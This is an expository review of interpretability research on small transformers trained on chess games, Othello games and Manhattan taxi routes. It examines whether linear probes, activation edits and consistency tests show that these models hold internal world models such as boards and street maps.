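| None | Original | 99.7% |
| None | Piece deleted | 41.0% |
| Edit from a linear probe | Piece deleted | 88.8% |
| Edits from sparse autoencoders | Piece deleted | about 41% |
| Activations from six tokens later added | Original | 55.0% |
| Activations from six tokens later added | Six tokens later | 62.0% |

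The figures for the linear probe come from nearly 500,000 edits, and they agree well with Karvonen's despite the different notation, training data and measure. When Davis and colleagues instead added random vectors of the same length as the probe's, the model's top choice stayed the same in 98.75 percent of cases, compared with 0.05 percent for the probe edit. A disturbance of this size therefore rarely changes the move unless it has the right direction.

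Adding activations from later in the same game worked badly, even though they came from a real position. Davis and colleagues suggest that these activations contain too much information. They include everything the network has computed at the later point, so adding them to the current activations mixes the two positions.

The sparse autoencoders (dictionaries) in this study had 12,288 patterns, or features, for representing each list of 768 numbers. Davis and colleagues derived piece directions from these features in two ways, but neither gave edits that improved on doing nothing by enough to matter in practice. The improvement was statistically significant because the sample was large. The researchers think the edits did poorly mainly because an autoencoder learns whatever features help it rebuild the activations, and those features need not represent single pieces on single squares.

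We can infer little about the chess model from the failure of the autoencoder edits. Linear edits to the same network worked, so the board information was there and had an effect. Someone who had tried only the autoencoder edits might have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use the board. A failed edit in any other model could also be due to the editing method.

In one example, Davis and colleagues did more than delete a piece. After 1.e4 d5, the model gives 75.8 percent of its probability to White's e-pawn capturing on d5. They edited the activations to put Black's d-pawn back on d7 and Black's e-pawn on e5. On that board, White's e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. The model then gave 76 percent to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn.

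The intervention edited the representation of the black pawns around the e4 pawn, but not that of the e4 pawn itself. The model still stopped moving the e4 pawn, which is hard to explain as mere suppression of the edited piece. But this is a single example from a very common opening, and a systematic version of this test would be more informative than another large set of deletions.

Edits to this kind of model also depend closely on their strength. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, varied the strength η in small steps over the first 25 moves of 500 games. At a suitable value, such as 0.3, the edited model put about 92 percent of its probability on legal tokens after the first move. The range that worked was narrow, and its centre for move x was approximately

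H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

The edit strength is 0.56 on the first move and almost exactly 0.3 from the fifth move on. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each new token contributes proportionally less to the activations, and that a strong edit later in the game risks overwriting finer information. If they are right, some edits at a fixed strength failed only because the strength was wrong for that point in the game.

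The random-vector control is also weaker than it looks, because a random direction in a list of 768 numbers is almost unrelated to nearly everything the network represents and so should have little effect. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* used a more demanding control. It tested the direction for an absolute pin against one for a broader concept, a king standing in line with an enemy piece that could attack along that line. The broader direction changed the output more than the pin direction did at the same strength, although the two were almost unrelated. The edits also changed the model's evaluation much more often than its recommended move.

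A comparable control for the deletion test would subtract the direction for a different piece, or for the same kind of piece on a different square. If deleting a pawn from a2 in the activations stopped the model from moving its pawn on c2, the edit would be less specific than the main results suggest. Karvonen reports no such control, and the random vectors don't replace it. The moves into vacated squares provide some evidence that the edit is specific, because they depend on which square it targets.

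Chess models may differ in how much they use the board. In a later study of other chess models, Balogh and Jelasity found signs of only a weak causal link between the board that a probe reads and the model's predicted move.

### One position, different move orders

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. For example, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 put the same pieces on the same squares. A network that works from the position should have similar activations in both cases, while one that works mainly from patterns in the text could have quite different activations.

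Davis and colleagues took 200,000 move sequences and selected positions that at least ten of them had reached. For each position, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations from the sequences that reached it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. They then subtracted the average similarity across activations in general.

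The excess was 0.04 for the initial encoding, 0.24 after the first layer and 0.70 after the last. At every layer, it was greater than chance would explain. The paper concludes from this that the network represents the position independently of how it was reached.

This conclusion is too strong for the test they ran. The test shows that activations for the same position are more alike than average, and increasingly so with depth, but not that they are the same. Sequences that reach the same position also tend to share most of their moves, as in the example above, and to have similar lengths, so their activations would be more alike than those of two random games even in a network with no representation of the board. At the last layers, the network has nearly finished predicting the next token, and the same position usually has the same good replies, so similar predictions could account for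 part of the similarity.

A better comparison would be with games of the same length that contain almost the same moves but end with one piece on a different square. If activations were still clearly more alike for games that reach the same position, shared text could not be the reason.

A chess model that completely ignored how a position was reached would be flawed, because castling rights depend on the history of the game. The test grouped move sequences only by the arrangement of pieces, so correct play may require some differences within the groups.

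### How a transformer can compute the board

Editing a representation can show that it affects the output without explaining how the network computes the representation. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei studied this computation in a GPT-2 style transformer trained on games in PGN. Mei describes the mechanism as previously unknown and proposes an algorithm by which the model computes the board.

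The notation and the design of a transformer limit how Chess-GPT can track the board. An ordinary chess program starts from the initial position and updates the board after each move. Chess-GPT can't do this throughout a long game, because each layer gets its information about earlier text from the output of the layer below. The smaller model has only eight sequential layers of computation, however many moves the text contains, so it has to process many moves at once.

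One possibility is to treat each square separately and look for the last move that affected it. Consider again the opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6. The work would divide roughly as follows:

1. Combine the characters of each move, so that "dxc6" becomes a black pawn capturing on c6.
2. For each square, find the most recent arrival. Three pieces have arrived on c6, and the latest is the pawn.
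3. Work out where each piece came from, and mark that square as empty unless another piece has arrived there since. The "d" in "dxc6" means that the pawn came from the d column, where Black's only pawn stood on d7.

These steps follow from the notation, not from Mei's analysis of a trained network. Attention can search earlier text for matches, which helps it find the latest arrival. Finding a move's starting square is harder, because PGN usually omits it and working it out can require knowing the board at the time of the move. For example, a knight that moves to d2 may have come from b1 or f3. Leaving out the last step gives the crude rule from the previous section.

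UCI poses a different difficulty, because to interpret "d7c6" the network must determine which piece stood on d7, and that may depend on earlier moves. An algorithm that explains a model trained on PGN may therefore not explain the model that Davis and colleagues trained on UCI.

Karvonen and colleagues found that linear probes recover little information about the board from Chess-GPT at some characters in the game text. They therefore measured the board at each period, which comes just before White's move. The network does not seem to keep an equally readable board at every point in the text, although the true board is unclear halfway through a move.

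The 16-layer model also takes about twice as many layers as the 8-layer model to reach comparable probe accuracy. Karvonen had expected that computing the board as early as possible would be most efficient, since this would leave more layers for choosing a move. The deeper model instead computes the board over more layers and ends up with a more accurate one. Any proposed algorithm has to account for this difference between networks trained on the same games.

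### Check and the plus sign

The network has to reconstruct most of what it needs to know about piece locations from the moves, but it can also detect check from the plus sign in the notation. A network trained to predict text may come to rely on that sign, even though a reader who knows the position doesn't need it.

In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg tested this by removing features that indicate check. They did the work in five days as a course project and warn that it may contain bugs. From a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of the 8-layer model, they selected 30 features that Karvonen and colleagues had found to be perfect indicators of whether the player to move was in check.

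Kutasov and Steinberg first established that these features affect the output. A player in check often has to move the king, which PGN writes as "K". When they set the features to 30 percent of their highest observed values, the model's score for "K" rose in positions with and without a check. The edit also raised the scores of some characters that could not come next in the text, so it did not isolate the effect of a check.

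They then took games in which White was in check and removed the "+" that marks it, so that an ending such as "Nd4+ 26." became "Nd4 26." while the moves and the true board stayed the same. The 30 features almost never became active, and the probability of a legal move fell from about 100 percent to 60 percent. In the other 40 percent, the model continued as if White were free to leave the king under attack.

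The model can work out a check from the moves. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut off the text just before the plus sign that marks a check, the model predicted the sign about 97 percent of the time. The notation hasn't yet revealed the check at that point, so the model must get it from the preceding moves. They don't report how often it predicts a plus sign where none belongs, but frequent mistakes of that kind would have made it worse at predicting its training text.

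The likely explanation is that the training games routinely mark moves that give check, so a missing mark is strong evidence that there is no check. A network could compute the check once, to predict the mark, and then rely on the mark when choosing the reply. Training on correctly written games would hardly ever penalise this. Removing the mark creates a conflict between the board and the notation that almost never occurred in training.

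The 60 percent legal share seems high enough to suggest that some information about the check still reached the output by another route. Kutasov and Steinberg argue that the share would have fallen further if the model had chosen at random among moves that would be legal without the check. But they give no figure for that comparison, and the model doesn't choose at random. Some natural moves, such as capturing the piece that gives check, are legal replies even if the model has not detected the check.

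The features also distinguish between kinds of check, which the sign alone does not. One responded to checks from a knight, another to a rook or queen attacking from the side, and another to a rook or queen attacking from above. The letter in the last move can identify a knight, but the direction of an attack depends on where the king stands. The network therefore seems to combine the sign with the positions of the pieces, and it largely fails to do this when the sign is missing.

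This changes how to interpret the perfect score for detecting check in the previous section. The probe had read a feature that the model does use, and the feature was always right in ordinary games. But the feature depended on the plus sign that marks check in the notation, and neither the probe score nor an edit to the feature could have revealed that. The deletion edits indicate that Chess-GPT can use an internal record of where the pieces stand, but it can still rely largely on the plus sign to detect check, even though check follows from the positions of the pieces.

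## Othello-GPT: the same test in a simpler game

Karvonen probed Chess-GPT for the board and then edited its activations, a method he took from earlier work on the board game Othello. These tests can be stricter in Othello than in chess, and several later researchers have studied Othello-GPT or close copies of it.

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, one playing black and the other white. The game starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

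Discs never leave their squares, so the list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied. It also shows who placed each disc, though missed turns complicate this. It doesn't directly show a disc's current colour, because a disc near the centre may flip several times during a game. Working out the colours requires tracking every flip, and each flip depends on the colours that earlier flips produced.

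### Nonlinear probes and the first edits

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, a network with 8 layers of 512 activations, like the smaller Chess-GPT. Each token stands for the square where a player puts a disc. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The first version's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 percent of positions and the second's in 5.17 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

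To check whether Othello-GPT had memorised games, the researchers trained another version without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, yet the new version's error rate was only 0.02 percent. Memorised sequences can't explain that result, although some test positions may have been familiar, since different sequences can lead to the same board.

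Linear probes did badly at labelling each square black, white or empty. Even at the best layer they got 20.4 percent of squares wrong, compared with 26.7 percent on an untrained network. When Li and colleagues used a small neural network as the probe instead, the error fell to 1.7 percent. The same probe still had an error of at least 25.4 percent on the untrained network, so it had not simply learned to compute the board itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

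They tested this by editing the activations. To flip one disc on the internal board, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe reported the new colour:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth to the last, because a later layer could otherwise restore the original disc.

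A model trained on random games should give every legal move about the same probability. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the model's N most probable moves should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted both the illegal moves among the top N and the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counts as two errors. Across 1,000 positions, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board, and the edit reduced this to 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

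In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the edits worked at least as well on impossible boards. This is stronger evidence than the deletion test on Chess-GPT, where a model could have scored well just by not moving the deleted piece. Othello-GPT had to add newly legal moves as well as drop illegal ones, and it could not have learned the right answers for impossible boards from its training games.

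### How relative coding made the linear probe work

Neel Nanda found that the labels caused the difficulty. He first described this in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and then in the paper with Lee and Wattenberg that introduced the labels "mine" and "yours". They used the network that Li's group had trained on random games, without changing its weights. The accuracies below are for the best layer.

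| Probe | Labels | Square accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The 75 percent is close to what a probe would score if it could detect which squares were occupied but picked their colours at random. On average over a game, a little under half the squares are empty. If a probe classifies all the empty squares and half the occupied ones correctly, its accuracy is about 73 percent.

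Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network itself uses relative colours. Some of its attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. Edits also became simpler, since adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the step-by-step method. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc with 0.02 errors, although a disc never disappears in a real game.

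In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a report from a research fellowship at the University of Chicago, Baldwin edited the model's representation of whose turn it was. He trained his own copy of the model on 5 million random games, and a probe identified the side to move with more than 99 percent accuracy. When he reversed the direction used by the probe after the first layer, the middle layers represented the board with "mine" and "yours" largely exchanged. In his example, the edited model gave high probability to nearly the right set of moves for the other player, plus two illegal ones. The network evidently uses the side to move when it computes the board state, as one would expect if it represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

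### What a probe can score without any flips

It is still unclear how much flips contribute to a score such as 75 percent, and the baseline from untrained networks doesn't settle the question. Li and colleagues report about 73 percent accuracy for linear probes on an untrained network, while Nanda and colleagues report about 35 percent, which is lower than a probe would get by predicting that every square is empty.

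Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, replaces the untrained network with a floor, which is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from simple facts about the input. The paper pairs this with a ceiling, the accuracy possible from the full input, and calls the gap between the two the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The formula is therefore the same one used earlier to calculate Chess-GPT's gain over the baseline, except that a floor replaces the untrained network.

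Garg built three floors from information that never includes a flip:

1. The first uses only the move number and the position of the square.
2. The second adds whether a player used the square in the last four moves, which player it was, and how far the square is from the latest move.
3. The third adds whether anyone has ever placed a disc there, which player did so, and how many moves ago.

The third floor describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. For each floor, Garg trained several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks and decision trees, and kept the best. The data covered all 64 squares of eight positions from each of 1,000 new random games. No game appeared in both the training and test sets. The probes read the original Othello-GPT on the same positions. The table gives the share of the headroom that each probe recovered.

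| Floor | Floor accuracy | Linear, absolute (0.745) | Neural network, absolute (0.892) | Linear, relative (0.986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Plus who placed each disc and when | 0.80 to 0.81 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

A classifier with no information about flips can label 80 percent of squares correctly. The linear probe in absolute coding reached only 74.5 percent. A probe can score below the 80 percent baseline because the baseline comes from a different method, and a probe that can't decode the network's encoding may well do worse.

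The floor also had an advantage because its best classifier was more flexible than a linear probe, so Garg repeated the comparison using only linear classifiers. In absolute coding, the floor fell to 0.762, still above the probe. A further test compared a linear classifier given only the record of placements with one given both the record and the network's activations. In absolute coding, the activations did not improve accuracy, which was 0.768 without them and 0.767 with them. In relative coding, they raised it from 0.808 to 0.989.

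That last comparison is the clearest evidence that the network's activations contain the results of flips in a linear form. The 45 percent for the neural network probe is less informative because that probe probably recovers less information than the activations contain. Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square, and it was 89 percent accurate, compared with 98 percent or more in the earlier studies. A floor that included rough guesses about flips would also be higher, and the relative probe would then recover less of the headroom.

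The paper re-examines published claims about only one board game, Othello, so chess still has no baseline of this kind. The nearest equivalent would be the crude rule described earlier, which places each chess piece on its destination square without removing it from the square it left. That rule would have to be refitted to the games Karvonen used, with a classifier that could learn which of the leftover copies are likely to be false.

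Probes on the same network and the same boards thus score about 75 or 99 percent, depending on whether the labels are absolute or relative. The relative probe finds nearly all the colours, so the lower score does not mean that they are missing from the activations. Nor does 75 percent show that the network knows three-quarters of the board, since a guesser who does not know that discs flip can score higher. For Chess-GPT, probes on untrained networks reached the same figure.

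High scores also need to be compared with a baseline. Another study that Garg re-examines probed a chatbot's activations for the user's age group and reached 98 percent accuracy, but a classifier given only the wording of the conversation also reached 98 percent. The relative Othello probe's 99 percent is impressive because its baseline is 81 percent.

### Where the edits stop working

Edits that worked nearly perfectly on average could still fail in particular positions. In one of Baldwin's examples, he edited the activations to flip the disc on A1, which should not have affected the legal moves. The probe then showed the disc on B2 flipped as well, and the model gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board he intended. The predicted moves were correct for the board that the probe now read from the activations.

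This happened because the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, as directions for neighbouring squares generally do. The network may store neighbouring discs in overlapping form, or the probe may have learned to use the state of B2 as a clue to the state of A1. We can't tell which from the probe's accuracy. Chess probes could have the same problem.

Baldwin also replaced the whole board at once. He ran the probe backwards to calculate 512 activations from a chosen board, then overwrote the network's own activations with them. This discarded anything at that point in the network that the probe did not capture. In his example, the model still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though less cleanly than usual. Across roughly 28,000 replacements, the method worked best after layers 4 and 5, while the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

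This suggests that the board the probe decodes contains most of what the later layers need. They may also need information from earlier moves, which attention continued to bring in. The replacements also worked much better than the chess experiment in which Davis and colleagues added activations from later in the game, perhaps because Baldwin inserted only a board.

His last experiment gives a reason to be cautious about scores of 99 percent. He trained a model on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, and probes identified the favoured corner with up to 99 percent accuracy. Probes on a model that had never seen such games reached 93 percent, presumably because a player's discs pile up in the favoured corner. The probe on the new model closed about 86 percent of the gap between 93 percent and perfect accuracy, which looks like good evidence that the model represents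 the preference.

Yet edits along the probe's direction mostly failed. Baldwin could sometimes change the model's first choice, but the original choice still ranked above the other legal moves, and he never completely reversed a preference. The edits also disturbed the internal board, which suggests that either the model or the probe had not separated the preference from the discs. A better editing method might succeed. Still, with the same type of network and probe, accuracy reached 99 percent for both the discs and the preference, but edits controlled the discs reliably and the preference very poorly.

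*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that even a model with one layer and one attention head encodes information about the board linearly. Deeper models used that information better, and edits worked only at certain layers and stages of the game. A one-layer network has little opportunity to work through a chain of flips, so it would be useful to know how far its probe scores exceed the 80 percent achievable from placements alone.

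### Many local rules

An accurate internal board could come from one general procedure or from many rules of thumb. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue that Othello-GPT mostly relies on rules of thumb. In their account, the network first computes the board from the moves, then the legal moves from the board.

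One rule they found in the first stage concerns four squares in a line. If a player has put a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a sensible guess, since a disc placed at the end of an occupied line will often have flipped its neighbours. But the rule ignores the neighbours' colours and whether the discs were trapped, so it is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine". The network still reaches the right colours in those cases, but it takes more layers.

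The rule is based on which squares are occupied, so it uses only information that is available very early. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 percent accuracy after the attention step of the first layer, before the network could have worked out many flips. The network can therefore apply the rule early and correct its mistakes in later layers. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues also observed that the estimate for a square often rises and falls from one layer to the next before it settles.

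Their evidence for the second stage comes from neurons, the units in the part of each layer that transforms the result of attention. A move in Othello is legal if a line of opposing discs runs from its square to a friendly disc. There are 1,036 such patterns, or 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detected, with an F1 score above 0.99, a group of patterns that make one particular move legal. Such neurons in three of the layers covered 75 percent of the patterns.

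Lin and colleagues then switched these neurons off one at a time. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percent and hardly affected other moves. No single neuron matters much in these layers, as one would expect if many overlapping rules contribute. In the last layer, switching a neuron off raised the probability of its move by 15 percent, so those neurons seem to suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this helps even out the probabilities, as training on random games requires. They acknowledge that the network could also contain a more compact algorithm in addition to the rules.

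The network also seems to use shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the probe had all 64 squares right with the first layer where the predicted moves were all correct. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared before the correct board, and this became more common as the board filled up. They suggest that simpler clues may be enough late in the game, because each empty square is then more likely to be a legal move. But edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network apparently combines a quick guess with a later check against the board.

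### Responses to illegal moves

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether the network follows the rules for how the board changes. In one experiment, they compared each of 1,000 moves that flipped exactly one disc with another legal move in the same position that left that disc alone. The two moves' effects on the probe's estimate for the disc differed by 14 logits, or a factor of about a million in the odds. Because the earlier moves were identical, only the choice of move could explain the difference.

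The model is less reliable over whole games than its score for single moves suggests. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by drawing moves at random according to its probabilities, and 115 of the games contained an illegal move. That is about 0.2 percent per move, compared with 0.01 percent when Li and colleagues looked only at the most probable move. Drawing at random sometimes selects moves to which the model gives a low probability, and a small chance of an illegal move at each turn adds up over 58 moves.

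They also inserted illegal moves into real games. An illegal move can put a disc on an occupied square, put one on an empty square without trapping any discs, or be legal only for the opponent. A linear probe on the activations at the inserted move distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one 94 percent of the time.

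The probe was worst at recognising moves to occupied squares, even though these are the easiest to detect from the text because they repeat an earlier token. Legal games never contain such a repetition, so detecting one would not have helped the network during training. Probe scores can therefore be lower for simple properties than for complicated ones, as they were for check in untrained chess networks.

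Cao and colleagues then looked for a sign of illegal moves that requires no labelled examples. They measured how much the activations change from one move to the next and found that they tend to change less than usual after an illegal move. This measure separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68, or 0.75 when computed on the features of a sparse autoencoder. The distributions overlap a great deal, and the threshold they chose would wrongly flag 37 percent of legal moves. They leave open whether the network uses any internal detection of illegal moves to avoid making them.

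### Whether local rules add up to a board

Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* questioned the contrast between rules and an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a machine ran all the checks at once, an observer without the program might see only a mass of unrelated rules. One commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, in which case the rules would be an algorithm in parallel form.

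The network's design makes a parallel solution likely. As with Chess-GPT, eight layers are too few to update the board after each of up to 60 moves. A separate component for calculating flips would also need the colours it had produced for earlier moves, but a transformer can't feed a layer's finished output back into the same layer. The network therefore has to work with partly finished boards, and one way to do that is to make guesses that are usually right.

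Local rules are also compatible with the results of the edits. The rule about A4 is part of how the network computes its board, while the edits show that later layers respond to the board however it was computed. A network could compute its board with thousands of unreliable rules and still use it to choose moves. But the board may be wrong in positions that the rules handle badly.

Several experiments could help distinguish a parallel algorithm from a loose collection of rules. Discs flip the same way along every line of the board, so an algorithm should have equivalent rules for equivalent lines, whereas a loose collection could have a rule for one line but not for its mirror image. Lin and colleagues propose rebuilding the network by hand from the rules they discover, and checking whether the original network's rare mistakes fall in unusual positions that the rules don't cover. If the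 rebuilt network made the same mistakes as the original, that would be strong evidence that the rules fully explain the original's behavior.

Illegal moves could provide another test. Suppose someone puts a disc on A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied but not trapped. An exact procedure would leave both discs unchanged, while the local rule would push the network's estimates for them towards "theirs". If the final internal board showed them flipped, the network would be applying the local rule instead of the exact procedure. Later layers might correct the mistake, so one would have to follow the estimates through every layer.

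A more direct approach is to test a model on a different kind of game from the ones it trained on. Baldwin trained a model on games by players who favoured a corner. It made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time in similar games and 98.6 percent in ordinary random ones. Illegal moves became seven times as common but stayed rare, so most of what the model had learned carried over. Models trained on championship games did much worse when Vafa and colleagues tested whether they treat identical boards alike and cope with unusual moves.

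## Taxi routes in New York: accurate probes and an inconsistent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model treats different routes to the same situation alike. They worked mainly with models trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride is a line of text that gives the origin and destination, a list of compass directions such as "north, northeast, east", and an end token. The text never states which intersection the taxi has reached along the way, but the origin and directions determine it, just as the moves of a chess game determine the position.

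Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. For two of their three training sets, they took real pickup and drop-off points from 2014 and computed the shortest route between them. One set used the true distances, and the other (noisy shortest paths) added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third set consisted of random walks, in which the taxi turned at random at every intersection.

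The models learned to give directions well. The model trained on shortest paths wrote the true shortest route 97 percent of the time for pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data.

### Compression and distinction

Suppose a town's streets form a four-by-four grid of intersections, and a taxi starts in the southwest corner. "East, north" and "north, east" lead to the same intersection, so the same continuations are legal after both routes. If a model allows "west" after "east, north" but not after "north, east", it has made a compression error.

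"East, north, north" takes the taxi one intersection further north than "east, north". The taxi can go in all four directions from either intersection, so the legal next moves are the same. But "north, north" is legal after "east, north" and runs off the map after "east, north, north". A model that accepts "north, north" after both routes has made a distinction error.

The idea comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states. It implies that for any two states that really differ, some possibly long continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. A model that predicted every legal next move perfectly would therefore have the whole structure right, but a nearly perfect model can still be far from the right structure. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the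 board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives all seven columns the same probability makes legal predictions in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

Each trial of the compression test used a state (an intersection and a destination) and two routes of equal length that lead to it. The model wrote 30 complete continuations of the first route. The pair of routes passed only if the model also gave every direction in those continuations a probability above 1 percent after the second route.

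The distinction test has two scores, recall and precision. A continuation separates two states if it is legal from one and illegal from the other. Recall is the share of separating continuations that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of continuations the model treats this way that do separate the states. A model that made the same predictions everywhere would pass every compression test but have zero recall, so the compression and distinction tests are both necessary.

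| Training data | Rides | Legal next move | Probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

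For the two models trained on shortest paths, a linear probe finds the right intersection more than 90 percent of the time, yet the models rarely make the same predictions after two routes to the same place. Their probe accuracy is almost as high as that of the model trained on random walks, but the other tests show a large difference between them and that model.

Size alone doesn't explain that difference. The model trained on noisy shortest paths has 1.5 billion weights, as many as the one trained on random walks. It was also trained on ten times as many rides as the model trained on plain shortest paths, but did no better. The difference may be partly due to the test routes, which Vafa and colleagues generated by random walks. Such routes often wander in ways that a shortest path never does, so the tests resembled the random-walk model's training data much more closely than that of the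 other two models.

A compression score of 50 percent also sounds worse than it is. If a continuation has 30 moves, one pair of routes involves 900 checks. If errors were independent, a model whose answers were inconsistent on 0.08 percent of these checks would fail half the pairs. Real errors cluster, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how severe the test is. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one move ahead, the model trained on random walks scored 100 percent.

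### The choice of threshold

Balogh and Jelasity object that the tests need a probability threshold and that the choice is ad hoc. A language model gives every token some probability, so somebody has to decide how much counts as accepting a move. Vafa and colleagues tried several values. These are the results for the model trained on random walks, from a run with larger margins of error than the main one:

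| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 99% | 11% |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts nearly everything, so it looks consistent but no longer distinguishes between places. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the models coherent, and their results support this. But at a threshold of 0.01 percent, this model does well on all three measures, so the finding that it fails for half of all states depends heavily on the threshold.

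A model can fail the compression test because it predicts well. In the rides with simulated traffic, earlier turns carry information about which streets were slow that day, so an ideal predictor could rightly give different probabilities after two routes to the same intersection. This can't explain failures on the random walks, where earlier turns reveal nothing about later ones beyond the taxi's current location and the number of moves so far.

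### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's directions imply. They had each model write routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced each route on the real map. Where a direction matched no real street, their algorithm added a false street, choosing the one that made as many of the later directions legal as possible.

Even for the model trained on random walks, the resulting map has streets that face east but are labelled "northwest", and others that would need bridges to cross their neighbours. About a fifth of this model's routes were invalid. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and randomly changed a direction in the same share of them. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they argue that the model's errors are not just slips in writing out routes from a correct map.

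This comparison leaves out the possibility that a driver has a perfect map but is mistaken about where he is. He would keep giving directions that fit the wrong place, and those would also require impossible streets. Changing one direction in a correct route does not imitate that mistake.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the models with detours. While a model wrote a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen direction with the legal direction to which it gave the lowest probability. With 1 percent of directions replaced, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 66 percent, and with 10 percent replaced it fell to 6 percent. For the model trained on random walks, 93 percent of routes were still valid with half the directions replaced, and 51 percent with three-quarters replaced. The compression and distinction scores had predicted this ranking, but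 the next-move scores had not.

### A good map, badly used

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and concluded that it does contain an accurate map. At the best layer, they could decode 99.6 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also edited the activations to move the model's representation of the taxi's position next to the destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, this made the model predict, in at least one case, the move that would complete the ride from the new position.

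To test for streets, the researchers added the activation direction for one intersection, supplied a legal move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 77 percent of streets. This is strong evidence that the network encodes much of the street plan, although "accurate" seems too strong a word when the test fails for almost a quarter of the streets.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to overlap between the directions that represent intersections, since more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activations. If the signal for the true intersection becomes weak, the signal for another can outweigh it, and the model then predicts moves that are legal at that other intersection. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in the training data. Many such mix-ups don't lead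 to illegal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Strengthening the signal for the true intersection removed 56 percent of the probability on illegal moves in one of the main kinds of failure and 75 percent in another.

They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test and could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score dropped from 98 to 17 percent, but the intersection remained decodable in nearly every case. The test therefore seems to detect problems later in the ride, rather than a failure to recognise that two routes have reached the same place.

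This is a good reply to the claim that the model's map is incoherent, but it doesn't make the model's directions more reliable. A nearly perfect probe and a causal edit can therefore both succeed on a network that still gives wrong directions in unusual conditions. The analysis described here covers only the best of the three models.

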